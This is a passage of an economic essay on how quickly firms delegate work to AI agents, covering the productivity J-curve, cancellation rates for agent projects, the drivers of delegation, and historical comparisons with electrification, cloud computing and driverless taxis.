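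Adding an agent to an existing process may achieve little. If a contract waits two days for each of four approvals, an agent that drafts it in ten minutes instead of three hours barely changes when the customer gets it. The larger gain comes from dropping approvals the firm no longer needs, but the managers who give them have to make that decision.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed the best-known account of such delays. In a 2019 chapter, they asked why productivity was growing slowly while AI advanced quickly, and concluded that the main reason was probably the time it takes to develop new processes, skills and complementary inventions. Their later work on the "productivity J-curve" explains why measured productivity can fall before it rises. Suppose ten of a firm's 100 employees spend a year writing down procedures and connecting agents to its systems.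 The firm pays the same wages and sells about 10% less, so its measured productivity falls, even though it has built something valuable. The gain appears only when the new system starts to work.

This account fits McKinsey's finding that AI use grew while its reported effect on profits didn't. It is also convenient for anyone selling AI, because a product that will never raise profits looks the same at first as one that needs more time. If the account is right, firms that have reorganised should eventually outperform similar firms that haven't. McKinsey's high performers fit that pattern, but only by their own estimates of their gains.

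Agents might shorten the delay because, unlike electric motors, they can do some of the installation. An agent can write the code that connects to an old database or turn a pile of emails into a procedure. OpenAI's records provide some evidence of this, since many messages from non-technical departments are about coding and running systems. But an agent can't give itself authority over another department's data, and getting that authority may be the slower part of the installation.

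### Abandoned projects

In June 2025 Gartner predicted that firms would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. The forecast has more than a year to run. Testing it would require a count that follows projects from mid-2025 and records what happened to each, and no one has published one.

The available figures do not measure the share of agent projects that are abandoned. Hale (2026), in *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'*, describes a report in which over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. That figure covers AI in general, not just agents, and counts firms rather than projects. If every firm ran ten projects and dropped one, 100% of firms would have abandoned a project but only 10% of projects would have ended.

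A 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence found that the average organisation had scrapped 46% of its AI proofs of concept before they reached production. By that standard, a 40% cancellation rate for agents would be ordinary. Agent projects could also still grow rapidly at that rate, because firms that start 100 projects, cancel 45 and then start another 100 have more than they began with. When a trial costs a few thousand dollars, cancelling nearly half may be a sensible way to find the jobs that suit an agent.

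Cancellations would be stronger evidence against the economic argument if firms were shutting down agents that had worked in production for a year, or going back to chatbots for the same task. Klarna made the best-known reversal, but it kept its agent.

### What speeds delegation

Of the factors that speed the change, better models have the most evidence. The share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without intervention doubled from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and the share for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed, so researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. But Cursor's customers also gave its agent more work, especially complex work, after new models came out. Progress has also been faster than informed forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at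 the end of the year was 24 hours, and by early March she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

The same tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete can represent different amounts of progress, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

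There is decent evidence that product design also matters. Programmers merged more code after Cursor made its agent the default, and people delegated more in Claude Code than in chat even with the same class of model, though neither comparison was randomised. The clearest example of a default's effect is Anthropic's switch from step-by-step approvals to automatic checks, which greatly reduced interruptions. A firm can reverse a default in an afternoon, so changes like this, whether towards more or less autonomy, could spread much faster than reorganisation.

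Shared connection standards probably speed the shift to agents, but this is mostly an assumption. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and OpenAI adopted it in March 2025. Connecting five agents to 20 business systems could take 100 connectors without a standard, but takes 25 pieces of software with one, one for each agent and each system. This reduces the technical work but doesn't settle what the agents are permitted to do. Nobody seems to have compared delegation at similar firms with and without the standard.

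Competition among AI companies is visible in falling token prices and in how quickly OpenAI and Anthropic copy each other's products, but the competitive pressure on their customers to adopt agents is largely assumed. Managers may well buy agents because they fear falling behind, but there is still no good evidence that firms without agents are losing customers to firms that have them.

### Electric motors, cloud computing and driverless taxis

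Whether the shift is fast depends on the comparison and on what one counts.

| Technology | Early date | Later milestone | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in American factories | First central power stations, early 1880s | About half of factories' mechanical power, around 1920 | about 40 |
| Cloud computing in the EU | Amazon begins renting out storage and computing, 2006 | 45% of firms with ten or more employees buy cloud services, 2023 | 17 |
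| Driverless taxis | Google starts its self-driving project, 2009 | Waymo opens rides with no driver to the public in Phoenix, 2020 | 11 |
| AI agents | Claude Code and Codex, 2025 | 40% of respondents at large organisations report scaling agents, 2026 | about 1 |

The comparison in the last row favours agents. A large organisation counts if it is scaling them in a single function, whereas the figure for electric motors measures how much of the work they did. The comparison with cloud computing is fairer because both figures count firms, though the EU's includes much smaller ones. Only 19% of those firms bought cloud services in 2014, eight years after Amazon launched its own. Agents have had an easier start because they reach customers through the internet and cloud services that earlier investment paid for. OpenAI thinks its typical business customers mostly still use simple chat assistants,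 but even their token use grew between 1.9-fold and 2.8-fold in a year.

Electrification is the better guide to when the gains arrive. The economic historian Paul David described how factories first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big improvements came in the 1920s, when each machine got its own motor and owners could lay out the floor to suit the work. A firm that gives agents to its staff but keeps every form, meeting and approval is at roughly the same stage as a factory with one large motor. It can presumably change faster than the factory did, because it doesn't have to replace a building.

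Cars are the closest parallel for removing supervision. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front, was on sale by the late 1990s, and driver assistance then spread to millions of cars whose drivers still had to pay attention. The public couldn't hail a car with nobody at the wheel until 2020, and then only in part of one metropolitan area. Progress also went backwards when California suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the next year. Most office mistakes do far less harm than a crash and are easier to reverse, so agents shouldn't need two decades to work unsupervised on routine jobs. For payment systems or medical decisions, the history of driverless cars suggests a slower change than the sales figures for coding agents do.
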